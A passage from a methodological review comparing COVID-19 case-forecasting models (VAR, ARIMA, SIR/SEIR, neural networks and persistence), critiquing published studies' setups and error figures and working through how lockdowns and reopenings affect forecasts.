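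The clearest evidence comes from Rockland County, where cases rose sharply for a week in early October. Shang and colleagues explain that the forecast from 23 July predicted a gradual rise, and that revising it would take at least several days of new data. A model that received the latest count every day would have started to respond on the second day of the spike, so the paper more likely reports a single long forecast than one updated daily.

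If so, the model correctly predicted that cases would rise slowly. Its forecast increases were between 75% and 135% over the 11 weeks, depending on the county, or roughly 1% a day. But this may be only because a stationary VAR's forecasts move back towards the average of the training period, which here included the spring wave. Starting from the low counts of July, such a model would predict a rise whatever was happening to transmission. The lag coefficients in the Manhattan equation add up to 0.83, and a total below 1 is consistent with this explanation, though the forecasts also depend on the other six equations. One forecast date and seven neighbouring counties whose cases moved together aren't enough to show whether the model detected a real trend.

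### The comparison with SIR projections

Shang and colleagues describe their results as significantly more accurate than many state and national SIR-type models. Like Wang and colleagues, they did not fit an SIR-type model themselves. Their evidence is that other groups' projections, mainly those of Imperial College London and the University of Washington, needed large and frequent corrections. According to their paper, the University of Washington's projections of total US cases by late October 2020, made between May and July, ranged from 4 million to 20 million.

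That is a wide range, but the comparison is unfair to SIR. The SIR projections were national and made months ahead, while states were closing and reopening, whereas the VAR forecast covered seven counties through a quiet late summer. An SIR model fitted to the same counties on 23 July might have done just as well. Shang and colleagues also argue that SIR models assume an S-shaped outbreak, whereas infections in New York fell more slowly than that shape allows. This criticism applies only to models with a constant transmission rate.

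Their conclusions about outside forces are more cautious than those of Wang and colleagues. The abstract suggests that a regional VAR may capture the effects of interventions better, but the model includes no measure of interventions. They acknowledge that New York's cases changed too little during the test to show how the model would handle a surge like those in Florida and Texas. They also call slow adjustment an inherent limitation of VAR, because the model reacts to events such as mass holiday travel or a new variant only after they have changed the case counts.

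## SIR-type models, ARIMA and VAR fitted to the same COVID-19 series

Wang et al. and Shang et al. both ranked VAR above models they had not fitted. Other teams have fitted competing models to the same COVID-19 counts and compared the errors directly. Simple models did well in most of these tests, although some of the largest differences in error probably come from how the teams set them up.

### VAR against models of a single series

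Assad, Cara and Ortega-Mier (2022) ran the widest test of VAR in *Comparing Short-Term Univariate and Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting Models in Infectious Disease Outbreak*. They forecast daily cases in 14 places: five health districts of Rio de Janeiro, the five regions of Italy, and California, Arizona, Nevada and Oregon. They fitted each model to 341 days of data and forecast the next 28. Six of the eight methods, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing and two neural networks, used only a place's own past cases. The VAR and one other multivariate method also used past cases from neighbouring places, but no weather or mobility data.

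The team ran two tests over the same 28 days. Each model forecast all 28 days at once in the first test, and seven days at a time in the second, receiving the new counts after each week. The team scored the forecasts by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which penalizes large misses more than the MAE does. ARIMA had a lower RMSE than the VAR in all 14 places in both tests. The table gives the RMSE for seven of those places in cases per day, with the VAR's first and ARIMA's second.

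| Place | Training period | 28 days at once | Seven days at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, district 2 | 67.7 / 59.5 | 100.3 / 51.5 | 58.7 / 46.4 |
| Rio, district 4 | 55.7 / 49.7 | 66.7 / 37.9 | 46.8 / 38.1 |
| Rio, district 5 | 83.0 / 67.4 | 118.5 / 112.0 | 71.1 / 63.2 |
| Oregon | 142.9 / 153.5 | 461.4 / 324.1 | 185.0 / 148.9 |
| California | 14,900 / 2,981 | 13,100 / 6,838 | 3,519 / 1,959 |
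| Central Italy | 2,331 / 243 | 4,750 / 418 | 1,027 / 382 |
| Italian islands | 3,686 / 127 | 1,534 / 490 | 1,024 / 156 |

The VAR's training errors in the last three rows can't be right. Yesterday's count is an input to each equation, so a least-squares fit can't be worse than using yesterday's count as the forecast. That forecast could hardly be off by 3,686 cases a day on islands where ARIMA was off by 127. The team may have compared some VAR forecasts with the wrong region's data, in which case the test errors for those places are also wrong.

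In the first four rows the training errors are believable, and ARIMA was still more accurate. With weekly updates, the VAR's errors were 13% to 27% higher. But the VAR had only one lag in Rio and two in the US, so it could not reproduce the weekly reporting cycle, while ARIMA had seven-day seasonal terms for every place in both. Some of the gap therefore comes from the missing weekly terms and is weak evidence about whether neighbours' cases are useful. In Italy, the VAR had too many lags. With 23 lags of five regions and a trend, each equation had 116 coefficients to estimate from 318 usable days.

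Latorre, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *Vector Autoregression for Forecasting the Number of COVID-19 Cases*, gave a VAR information from outside the case counts. They forecast daily cases in Metro Manila with eight lags of cases and of a mobility index built from Google's location data. A second version added the volume of Google searches about COVID-19. The mean percentage errors over three eight-day tests were:

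| Test period | Cases and mobility | With searches added |
|---|---|---|
| 11–18 August 2021 | 15.9% | 21.1% |
| 15–22 September 2021 | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| 28 January–4 February 2022 | 74.2% | 21.4% |

Adding search data made the forecast worse in August, barely changed it in September and improved it greatly in January, as the Omicron wave was subsiding. It cut the average error over all three tests from 36% to 20%, but that gain came entirely from the one week in January. Over the first two tests, it raised the average error from 17% to 19%.

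Latorre and colleagues also ran Granger causality tests, which check whether past values of one series improve the prediction of another within the training data. The test for searches was clearly significant in September (p = 0.001), but adding searches to the model reduced that month's forecast error by only 0.3 percentage points. A significant Granger test is therefore weak evidence that a covariate will improve forecasts. The team did not test a model with past cases alone, so the value of the mobility data is unknown.

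An earlier VAR of cases and deaths in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait was compared with a single-series model. The researchers used a year of data from March 2020, smoothed it with a seven-day average and kept the last ten days for testing. The VAR's mean errors for daily cases in the three countries were 0.35%, 2.03% and 3.75%, respectively. For the Emirates, they also fitted an autoregression to cases alone. Its error for the cumulative total was 0.0063%, against 0.0017% for the VAR.

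That is almost a fourfold difference, but in a country with 400,000 cumulative cases the two errors would be about 25 and 7 cases. The difference also comes from a single ten-day period in one country. Smoothing made the task easier. If each average covered the latest seven days, as rolling averages usually do, the first day's target contained six known counts, the second day's five, and so on. Over ten days, 30% of the daily counts in the targets would have been known before the forecast began.

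### Why past cases can be enough

ARIMA can compete with a VAR that uses the same past cases and additional data because, as Zellner and Palm explained in 1974, each series in a VAR also follows an equation containing only its own past values and past errors. This equation is an ARMA model, which is ARIMA without the differencing.

The weekly model of cases and temperature from the first section shows how the second variable drops out:

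C(t) = 200 + 0.9C(t−1) − 10T(t−1) + e₁(t)

T(t) = 2 + 0.8T(t−1) + e₂(t)

Write the case equation for the previous week, multiply it by 0.8 and subtract it from this week's:

C(t) − 0.8C(t−1) = 40 + 0.9C(t−1) − 0.72C(t−2) − 10[T(t−1) − 0.8T(t−2)] + e₁(t) − 0.8e₁(t−1)

By the temperature equation, the square bracket equals 2 + e₂(t−1). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

C(t) = 20 + 1.7C(t−1) − 0.72C(t−2) + e₁(t) − 0.8e₁(t−1) − 10e₂(t−1)

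The only part of temperature left in the equation is its unpredictable part, e₂. The last three terms are noise correlated only between consecutive weeks, so a single moving-average term can represent them. The result is an ARMA model with two autoregressive terms and one moving-average term. The same steps work when cases also influence the second variable, as they might if it were mobility.

The ARMA model can lose accuracy because it has no direct measurement of e₂. Suppose the random errors in cases have a standard deviation of 50 and are independent of those in temperature. If temperature always followed its predictable path, both models would have a typical one-week error of 50 cases. If temperature typically departs from that path by 1°C, the ARMA model's error rises to 52.3, and at 2°C it rises to 57.3, while the VAR's error stays at 50. A covariate therefore improves forecasts to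 the extent that its movements cannot be inferred from past cases.

These figures assume that the forecaster knows the coefficients exactly. Estimating k coefficients from n observations multiplies the variance of the one-step forecast error by roughly 1 + k/n. With 240 observations and typical temperature departures of 1°C, the VAR loses its advantage once its case equation has about 27 coefficients, compared with four in the ARMA model. Wang and colleagues' equation had 41, so their covariates would have needed to provide more new information than temperature does in this example to offset the added estimation error.

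In larger systems, the single-series equations can become very long. Cubadda, Hecq and Palm (2008) state in *Studying co-movements in large multivariate data prior to multivariate modelling* that a series from a VAR with n variables and p lags needs at most np autoregressive terms and (n−1)p moving-average terms. For Wang and colleagues' model, the limits are 40 autoregressive and 32 moving-average terms, far more than forecasters would normally fit. Short ARIMA models still often forecast well, and Cubadda and colleagues show that this can happen when the variables share common movements. With four variables and two lags, the limits are eight autoregressive and six moving-average terms, but they fall to two of each if a single common cycle drives all four series.

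Neighbouring regions in the same epidemic wave come close to that situation. Case counts in one region then contain much of the information in the others, which may be one reason Assad and colleagues' VAR gained so little from the other regions' data.

A covariate is more likely to help in forecasting imported cases, because they depend on outbreaks elsewhere and on how many people travel. Choi and Ahn used mobile phone roaming data as a covariate in a study of imported cases in South Korea (*How do the smart travel ban policy and intercity travel pattern affect COVID-19 trends?*). Their ARIMAX model forecast more accurately than ARIMA, and the roaming data were associated with imported cases 12 days later. With this lag, a forecaster can predict up to 12 days ahead using roaming data that are already known.

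### SIR-type models against ARIMA

In Abolmaali and Shirzaei (2021), *A comparative study of SIR Model, Linear Regression, Logistic Function and ARIMA*, ARIMA appears to beat SIR by a huge margin. The mean squared errors for the four countries were:

| Model | US | India | Brazil | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 8,127.7 | 3,781.9 | 8,430.9 | 7,321.2 |
| Linear regression | 3,241.2 | 3,561.3 | 2,658.1 | 2,601.8 |
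| Logistic curve | 678.7 | 631.3 | 731.0 | 1,501.1 |
| ARIMA | 120.2 | 146.8 | 165.4 | 102.7 |

The SIR model had little chance of forecasting well, though. Abolmaali and Shirzaei gave it a population of 1,000 and one infected person, with β = 3.524 and γ = 3.45 per day. Those rates imply that people stay infectious for about seven hours and that R₀ is 1.02. With these values, the number of infectious people peaks at 1.2 per thousand on about the fifth day, then declines. Rescaling the population could not make that curve resemble an epidemic that was still spreading after six months.

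The errors are also hard to interpret. The square root of 120.2 is 11, and an average miss of 11 cases is implausible for a country that had recorded more than five million. The figures are presumably in some other unit, which Abolmaali and Shirzaei do not state. They judged the SIR model by how well its curve fitted the data, but trained ARIMA on 180 days and tested it on the rest. Their results show that this SIR model fitted badly, but they show little about how well a reasonable one would have forecast.

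Thammawijaya and Suphanchaimat (2024), in *Accuracy of COVID-19 Prediction Modeling Techniques*, ran a much fairer test in Thailand. They compared an SEIR model, ARIMA and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed to retain information from earlier in a sequence. They first fitted all three to 52 weeks of data from 2020, then refitted them every week until June 2021 and forecast one, two, four and eight weeks ahead.

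The researchers updated the SEIR model's β each week from an estimate of the effective reproduction number. When the average error over the latest four weeks exceeded 30%, they also adjusted the model's starting values, with the approval of an epidemiologist and an infectious disease expert. Software chose the ARIMA orders automatically. The table gives the mean absolute error in weekly cases, with the mean percentage error in brackets.

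| Weeks ahead | SEIR | ARIMA | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,349 (21.1%) | 2,466 (22.5%) | 2,224 (19.7%) |
| 2 | 2,854 (32.4%) | 2,805 (30.9%) | 2,111 (29.0%) |
| 4 | 3,373 (49.8%) | 3,630 (53.6%) | 2,897 (47.8%) |
| 8 | 4,169 (78.7%) | 5,002 (84.9%) | 3,985 (75.0%) |

Forecast error depended far more on the horizon than on the model. The SEIR and ARIMA models performed almost equally well for the first two weeks, as expected when β has just been updated. At eight weeks, the SEIR model's absolute error was 17% lower than ARIMA's, but its forecasts were still wrong by 79% on average.

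The authors do not state whether the experts adjusted the SEIR model during the epidemic or years later, when they knew what had happened next. The comparison also lacks a persistence forecast. All three models tended to lag behind the reported cases, as persistence does. Their one-week errors were about 20%, which persistence would have matched if counts typically changed by a fifth from one week to the next.

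Thammawijaya and Suphanchaimat recommend ARIMA for routine short-range forecasts because it is easier to run, and SEIR for comparing the likely effects of different control measures. That seems sensible, at least where the recent trend is likely to continue, because the two models had such similar errors.

### A transmission rate frozen for 223 days

Satwani and Mishra (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches*, report a more dramatic result from India, the US, Italy and Japan. They trained an SEIR model on data up to 29 July 2022, letting β change smoothly over time, and tested it on the 223 days to 9 March 2023. Two hybrids combined the SEIR model with machine learning, one by predicting β and the other by correcting the model's errors. They also tested a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and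 persistence. Persistence won everywhere, as these mean absolute errors in daily cases show:

| Country | SEIR | Hybrid, predicted β | Hybrid, corrected errors | Random forest | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3,122 | 3,122 | 4,377 | 5,875 | 179 |
| US | 29,660 | 29,754 | 28,303 | 30,247 | 2,207 |
| Italy | 15,232 | 15,256 | 13,875 | 7,174 | 759 |
| Japan | 76,393 | 76,193 | 75,810 | 77,270 | 3,302 |

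The persistence forecasts, however, were made only one day ahead. Each used the true figure for the previous day, while the SEIR model ran for seven months with the β it had reached in July. Satwani and Mishra describe both procedures openly. They report that persistence's advantage is statistically significant (p < 0.001 in every comparison), but one-day forecasts still aren't comparable with forecasts made months earlier.

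Persistence also benefited from the smoothing. Each day's figure is the average of the seven days centred on it, so yesterday's figure includes the counts for today, tomorrow and the day after, which a real forecaster could not have had.

The SEIR model's failure illustrates how small errors can grow in long forecasts. If the estimated growth rate is wrong by 0.01 per day, the forecast will be off by about 7% after one week, 32% after four weeks and a factor of nine after 223 days. In India, the SEIR model's percentage error was 100.00%, so it forecast practically no cases for the whole period. None of the SEIR, hybrid or random forest models predicted the new waves. Holding the transmission rate constant for months is a bad way to forecast, but the experiment does not show how well an SEIR model would do if it were refitted every week and compared with persistence at the same horizon.

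The evidence against the random forest is stronger because it did receive new case counts during the test, though these were at least a week old. In India, its average error was almost twice that of forecasting zero cases every day.

Machine learning added little to the hybrids. Using it to predict β changed almost nothing. Using it to correct the SEIR model's errors reduced the RMSE by 1% to 13% in all four countries, but raised the mean absolute error in India by 40%.

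### Why small comparisons disagree

Forecasts look more accurate when they are scored on cumulative cases instead of new cases. Suppose a country has recorded a million cases and reports 10,000 more the next day. A forecast of 5,000 new cases is wrong by half, but its error in the cumulative total is only about 0.5%. The same forecast would have a larger percentage error early in an epidemic, when the total is smaller. Percentage errors in cumulative cases therefore cannot be used to rank models tested on different countries or dates, even when the papers use the same error formula.

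Choosing a model by its training error can mislead just as badly. In Assad and colleagues' study, neural networks had the lowest training error in all 14 places, but they were the best single-series method in only five when forecasting 28 days at once, and in two with weekly updates. For north-western Italy, one network's RMSE rose from 71 cases in training to 2,718 over the 28-day test, while ARIMA's rose only from 430 to 611.

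SEIR models can have the same problem if β varies over time. Satwani and Mishra warn that fitting β to the whole series, including the test period, gives the model information about the future. In their study, such a fit would have made the SEIR model look substantially better.

Results from a single test period depend a lot on chance. Assad and colleagues tested 14 places, but over only four weeks in each, and case counts in places within a country tend to rise and fall together. They found that the same type of single-series model did best in both tests in only five places, even though the tests covered the same 28 days. The large multi-team comparisons reduce this problem by scoring forecasts made on many dates. Most of the small studies also use later, corrected figures instead of vintage data (the figures available on the forecast date).

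Without a baseline, readers cannot tell how difficult the forecast was. Latorre and colleagues graded their forecasts on a fixed scale that rates an error of 11–20% as good and 21–50% as reasonable. But an error of 15% may be excellent at the start of an Omicron wave and poor in a month when cases hardly change. The Gulf VAR paper compared its new model's error with published errors from other countries, which has the same weakness.

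Researchers also tend to put more work into the model they propose than into the models they compare it with. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Quantitative Analysis of COVID-19 Forecasting Models*, measured how much this could matter. They forecast cases and deaths in five US states with SARIMA, an SEIR model with added hospital compartments, and a transformer (a neural network) that looked for similar patterns in other states. They tried many settings for each model and three lengths of training data.

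Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the length of training data or the model's settings. For cases seven days ahead, choosing the best model instead of the middle-ranking one improved their accuracy score by 27% on average, compared with 22% for choosing the best length of training data and 16% for choosing the best settings instead of average ones. At 28 days, the figures were 28%, 16% and 10%. But the effects of training length and settings are large enough to change a ranking if a team chooses them carefully for one model and carelessly for another.

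The percentages are probably too high, because Zhao and colleagues picked the best options using the same final 7 or 28 days they used to measure the improvement. A forecaster has to choose before seeing those days, and some of the choices that looked best on those days would have done no better than average in the following month.

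## When restrictions change: lockdowns and reopenings in 2020

In 2020, governments repeatedly changed how fast COVID-19 spread by closing schools and businesses, banning gatherings and later lifting those rules. These policy changes are a good test of Wang and colleagues' claim that SIR and ARIMA perform poorly when an outside force acts on an epidemic. Imposing or lifting restrictions mainly affects the transmission rate, β, and can do so within days, whereas vaccination gradually reduces the number of susceptible people.

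### A lockdown in SIR and ARIMA forecasts

Suppose a city reports 1,000 new cases a day, almost everyone is still susceptible, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. Infections grow at r = β − γ = 0.2 per day. An SIR model with constant β forecasts 1,000 × e^(0.2 × 14), or about 16,400 cases a day in two weeks. A random walk with drift on logged counts, the simplest ARIMA model for a growing epidemic, gives the same figure.

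Today a lockdown cuts β by 73%, to 0.08. New infections immediately fall by the same proportion, and the growth rate becomes −0.02. If tests found infections immediately, there would be about 200 cases a day in two weeks. If reports lag infection by a week, reported cases keep rising for several more days and then drop, reaching about 940 a day after two weeks, and both forecasts are more than 17 times too high. (A count of people currently infectious would not drop suddenly. After two weeks it would be about 760 without the delay and 3,500 with it.)

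The table shows the forecasts as new reports arrive, with the one-week delay. Besides persistence, it includes two forecasts that extend average daily growth on the log scale, one using the past 28 days and the other the past 7.

| Days since lockdown began | Latest count (persistence) | 28-day trend | 7-day trend | Outcome 14 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 16,400 | 16,400 | 940 |
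| 6 | 3,320 | 54,600 | 54,600 | 830 |
| 7 | 1,080 | 9,180 | 1,260 | 820 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 6,220 | 320 | 770 |
| 14 | 940 | 3,700 | 710 | 710 |

The trend forecasts are worst on day 6, just before the drop appears in reported cases. The 28-day trend is still five times too high on day 14 because most of its data predate the lockdown. The 7-day trend recovers sooner, but on day 10 it extrapolates the one-off drop as a continuing decline and forecasts less than half the true number. Persistence is close on day 0 only by luck, because the rise still to come and the drop after it almost cancel out.

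An SIR model can recover in the same way if the analyst re-estimates β from recent data. With a single β for the whole period, it can do worse than the 28-day trend because its curve may not pass through the latest count. Forecasts also recover more slowly in practice than in the table, because delays differ between patients, which spreads the drop over several days and makes it harder to distinguish from noise.

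Reopening produces the opposite error, with forecasts that are too low. If the city has 1,000 reported cases a day under lockdown and lifting the rules raises β from 0.08 to 0.2, both models forecast about 760 cases a day two weeks later. With the same reporting delay, the actual count is about 4,400 a day.

### When mobility data help

A VAR can do better if one of its series responds to the lockdown before reported cases do. Suppose it includes a mobility index, m, that is normally 1, and that transmission is proportional to mobility. The daily growth rate of reported cases is then 0.3m − 0.1, where m is the value from a week earlier. The lockdown lowers m to 0.27.

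If the VAR has the right coefficient and mobility stays low, it forecasts a week of growth followed by a week of slow decline, giving about 3,500 cases. This is much closer to 940 than 16,400 is, but it is still too high because the equation leaves out the one-off drop in new infections. Adding a term for the change in mobility could capture that drop.

The VAR estimates the coefficient on mobility from its training data. Suppose it has 60 days of data, and growth varies randomly from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05. If mobility had a standard deviation of only 0.03 over those days, the 95% interval for the coefficient is 0.3 ± 0.42, which includes zero. The two-week forecast could then be anywhere from about 400 to 31,000 cases. If the data include an earlier lockdown and mobility had a standard deviation of 0.3, the range narrows to about 2,800 to 4,400. If mobility never changed,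 the VAR cannot estimate its coefficient.

A stationary VAR must also forecast mobility, and its forecast moves back towards the average even if the government has announced a month-long lockdown. If the mobility equation closes a tenth of the gap each day, the case forecast rises from 3,500 to about 5,200. The forecast for the first week doesn't change, because growth that week depends on mobility the forecaster has already observed.

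This advantage is not specific to VAR, since an ARIMAX model with mobility as a regressor or an SIR model with β tied to mobility could use the same early warning. Wang and colleagues' VAR had no mobility series, so a lockdown would have affected its forecasts only through changes in cases, deaths and recoveries.

### The Lucas critique

Even a well-estimated coefficient can stop applying. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change how they make decisions when policy changes, so relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another. He was criticizing the large economic models then used to evaluate policy, though he accepted that they could be good at short-term forecasting.

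The critique applies most directly to a VAR's mobility equation. If the government imposed restrictions in every past surge, the fitted equation will associate rising cases with falling mobility. The VAR will then forecast the same fall in the next surge, even if the government has promised to keep everything open. The effect of mobility on cases can change too. A 20% fall in travel may cut transmission less once people wear masks, because each trip already carries less risk.

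An SIR model is partly protected from the critique because γ depends on how long people stay infectious, and a lockdown should have little effect on that. But the critique does apply to β, the parameter that matters most, because β depends on how often people meet as well as on the virus. The critique matters much less for any of the three models when the forecast is one week ahead and the rules don't change.

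Relations between series can also change for reasons unrelated to policy decisions. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2021), in *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data*, divided deaths by confirmed cases two weeks earlier. In the US this ratio fell steadily until early July 2020 and then stabilized. They suggest that wider testing was one cause, since it finds milder cases, and that better treatment may have helped. A VAR with a fixed coefficient between cases and deaths would have missed the change. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) demonstrates its software on a similar relation, between weekly US deaths and the previous week's cases, with at least two breaks expected during 2020 and 2021.

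### Change points in Germany

The SIR model's usual remedy is to let β change. Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, fitted an SIR model to German case reports up to 21 April 2020. It allowed β to move to a new level up to three times, over a few days each time. The team estimated γ at 0.13 and obtained these values:

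| Period (2020) | β | Growth per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6 March | 0.43 | 30% |
| 6–15 March | 0.25 | 12% |
| 15–23 March | 0.15 | 2% |
| From 23 March | 0.09 | −3% |

The dates are close to those of three government measures. Germany cancelled large events around 9 March, closed schools and many shops on 16 March and banned most gatherings on 23 March. However, the team had assumed in advance that changes were likely around those dates, although looser assumptions gave consistent results. A model with three changes also fitted the data only slightly better than one with two, by less than one standard error of the comparison score. *Change points in the spread of COVID-19* (2020), a rival analysis, questions whether the German measures were effective. The dispute matters to forecasters because an announced closure is a less useful signal if people had already changed their behaviour.

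The model is less useful on the day of a change. Dehning and colleagues estimated a median delay of 11.4 days between infection and report, and each change took about three days to unfold, so its effect showed up in the case counts after about two weeks. The effect of the 6 March change would have become clear around 20 March, when the second change had happened and the third was three days away. The first change alone would have made a forecast that extrapolated 30% daily growth from 17 March more than 12 times too high after two weeks.

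An SIR modeller can account for an announcement in a forecast before its effect appears in the data. Dehning and colleagues report that by 1 April they had evidence for the first two changes and had predicted the third. They propose using the sizes of past changes to set the likely range for the next one. This is an advantage over plain ARIMA, but the forecast still depends on an assumption about how people will respond. In the team's simulations, moving strict distancing five days earlier or later changed the cumulative number of cases more than threefold.

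Other models let β change continuously. *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters* describes one designed for forecasting COVID-19. In *Global short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases*, Oliveira and Moral (2021) forecast up to seven days ahead using a statistical model whose autoregressive coefficient also changes over time.

Estimating how β changed in the past is easier than forecasting how it will change. If log β follows a random walk, the best guess for β on every future day is its latest value. Suppose β is now 0.2 and typically moves by 5% a day. Even if the current state of the epidemic were known perfectly, the upper limit of the 95% interval for new infections would be about 2.5 times the central forecast after two weeks and more than eight times after four. The lockdown in the worked example cut β by 73% in one day, a change that would have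 almost no probability under this model.

### Intervention terms in ARIMA

ARIMA has its own version of a change point. In 1975, George Box and George Tiao published a method for adding the effects of known events. The analyst adds variables that switch on at the date of the event. In the worked example, the daily change in logged reports, w, would follow

w(t) = 0.2 − 1.32P(t) − 0.22S(t) + e(t)

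The pulse, P, is 1 on the day the drop appears in the reports and 0 on all other days. The step, S, is 0 through that day and 1 afterwards. The pulse reproduces the sudden 73% drop in new infections, and the step changes the growth rate from 0.2 to −0.02. To model a gradual effect, the analyst can set each day's effect to half the previous day's effect minus 0.11. The growth rate is then 0.11 below its original value on the first day, 0.165 below on the second and eventually 0.22 below.

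*Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns* (2020) used similar terms in a model of electricity demand. It estimated the effect of the shutdowns by simulating demand from 1 March 2020 with the estimated breaks, then with the breaks set to zero, and taking the difference. This works well for an event that has already affected the data. Before a first lockdown, S is always zero, so its coefficient can't be estimated. The analyst can reuse the first lockdown's estimate to forecast the effect of a second, but people may comply less or the rules may be weaker.

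### Forecasts that adapt after a break

Another approach is to recover quickly from the break instead of trying to predict it. Doornik and colleagues split the cumulative counts into a trend, a weekly pattern and a remainder. They estimated the trend from short moving windows of data, using an algorithm to select the points where its slope changed. They damped the trend in their forecasts so that recent growth did not continue at full strength, and they forecast no more than seven days ahead.

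Their main method ranked fourth of 16 models for US deaths one week ahead between May and July 2020, and eleventh of 30 from August to early January. For cases in the later period, it ranked nineteenth of 29, and 27% of outcomes were above its 80% interval, compared with an ideal of 10%. Damping may have contributed, since it lowers forecasts during a surge. Deaths were also easier to forecast, because a change in transmission takes longer to affect them.

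Adaptive methods still produce wrong forecasts until the break appears in the data, and sometimes for a while afterwards. *Short-Term Covid-19 Forecast for Latecomers* (2020), which describes a statistical model for very short horizons, warns that a break may worsen its forecasts a few days later. Doornik and colleagues do not model interventions, and they hope their forecasts will prompt policies that make those forecasts wrong. If that happens, the forecast errors are harder to interpret.

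### Real-time forecasts during Germany's semi-lockdown

Forecasts made at the time provide the best evidence of how these approaches performed when restrictions changed. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) collected weekly forecasts from 13 teams between October and December 2020. They published their evaluation plan before collecting any forecasts. In early November, Germany went into a partial lockdown and changed its testing rules. The rise in cases flattened, but many of the models kept forecasting growth.

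The table shows the mean absolute error in weekly German cases for some of the forecasts.

| Forecast | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SEIR-type model, no interventions (Epi1Ger) | 7,798 | 29,190 |
| Effective reproduction number held at its latest value (EpiNow2) | 11,171 | 37,338 |
| Human judgement (EpiExpert) | 12,333 | 30,329 |
| Exponential smoothing | 15,383 | 44,481 |
| Persistence | 18,475 | 32,690 |
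| SEIR-type model with interventions (DELPHI) | 41,313 | 78,872 |

The human forecasters adapted faster than many of the models in November, probably because they could consider the new rules before the rules affected case counts. Two models with no information about interventions, Epi1Ger and EpiNow2, also adapted quickly. Including interventions in a model did not guarantee a good forecast. DELPHI was designed to account for changing interventions, but it did much worse than persistence. The scoring exaggerated this gap somewhat, because the organizers gave each missing forecast the worst score from any model that week.

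Five of the six forecasts were reasonably close one week ahead, and four of those beat persistence. At two weeks, only Epi1Ger and the human forecasters beat it, by 11% and 7%. Persistence is accurate when cases are flat, as they roughly were in Germany for half of the study. But across both countries, Bracher and colleagues found that almost no case forecast did meaningfully better than persistence beyond one or two weeks. *Feasibility of very short-term forecast models for COVID-19 hospital-based surveillance* suggests a reason: the conditions behind a forecast can change substantially within two weeks.

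The German and Polish results showed no clear advantage for any type of model. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) also found that mechanistic and statistical models performed about equally well overall. The worked example would suggest this, since both types usually extend recent growth.

### Projections made months ahead

The best-known failures of SIR-type models in 2020 were in much longer-range forecasts. *Inefficiency of SIR models in forecasting COVID-19 epidemic* (Moein, Nickaeen and colleagues, 2021) fitted an SIR model to hospital admissions in Isfahan province, Iran, from 14 February to 11 April 2020. It used four successive values of R₀ to reflect changes in distancing, then projected the rest of the epidemic under good, feasible and bad scenarios.

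The feasible scenario matched daily admissions until mid-June, about two months into the forecast. A larger wave began in July. Even the bad scenario, in which people returned to normal life, projected 22,175 admissions in total, with a second peak unlikely, but there had been 43,293 admissions by 22 October.

Moein and colleagues conclude that the SIR framework does not suit COVID-19, but their parameters probably explain much of the model's failure. Their highest R₀ was 1.0165. In an SIR model with that value, infections stop growing once 1.6% of the population is immune, which made a second wave almost impossible. Dehning and colleagues estimated an R₀ of 3.4 from early German data, which raises that threshold to about 70%. Abolmaali and Shirzaei's SIR model had a similar fault, with an R₀ of 1.02. A more realistic R₀ would have allowed a second wave in Isfahan, but forecasting it would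 still have required predicting when people would start mixing again.

Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, checked a much larger set of projections, for 72 places in ten countries. The projections came from Covasim, an agent-based model that simulates individual people and their contacts at home, school, work and in the community. The team made them in mid-2020 to help choose sites for vaccine trials. They covered cases from 15 September to 31 October, two to three months ahead. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about SIR models and provide little evidence about short-term forecasts.

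For each place, the team ran five scenarios. One kept the existing restrictions, and the others increased transmission by 10% or 20% after six or ten weeks. For places with a resurgence, the team ran similar scenarios with tighter restrictions. The lowest and highest results formed the projected range, and the actual case count fell within that range in 27 places.

| Assumption about policy | Inside the range | Outside the range |
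|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 26 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 19 |

Of the 17 factors the team examined, a correct policy assumption was the only statistically significant predictor of success after adjustment for the others. It multiplied the odds of success by 15.04, with a 95% interval from 2.20 to 208.70. The interval is so wide partly because only two projections succeeded with an incorrect assumption. The team acknowledges that the result is partly true by definition, since a projection for a scenario that never happened is not really a failed forecast. About half of the projections missed even when the policy assumption was correct, which may be more informative.

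The projection was too low in 78% of the misses. Wrong assumptions about testing may have contributed, because more tests find more cases, and the assumed testing rate was within 25% of the actual rate in only 14 places. In Paris, the model projected that 0.41% to 0.52% of the population would test positive over 30 days, but 3.70% did.

A projection could count as successful even if its range was too wide to be useful for planning. The successful projection for New York ranged from 741 to 416,358 new infections. Houdroge and colleagues recommend updating projections whenever policy changes and working with people who know what governments are likely to do.

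### Forecasting the peak and the end of a wave

Knowing the rules in force may still not be enough to forecast when cases will peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argued this in *Predictability* using an SIR model with an extra compartment for susceptible people in confinement. People enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, for example to do essential jobs or because they stop following the rules. In the long run, a fraction p/(p + q) of the uninfected population is outside confinement, so the epidemic shrinks only if R₀ × p/(p + q) is below 1.

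A small difference in p can determine whether infections eventually grow or decline. In one of the paper's examples, β is 0.425, people leave the infectious group at a rate of 0.021 per day, q is 0.062 and p is 0.007. The long-run reproduction number is about 2.05, so infections eventually grow by about 2% a day. If p is 0.003 instead, the long-run reproduction number is 0.93 and infections eventually decline. Yet growth slows at first in both cases, and 18 days into confinement the numbers of infectious people differ by only about 6%, less than the noise in most case data.

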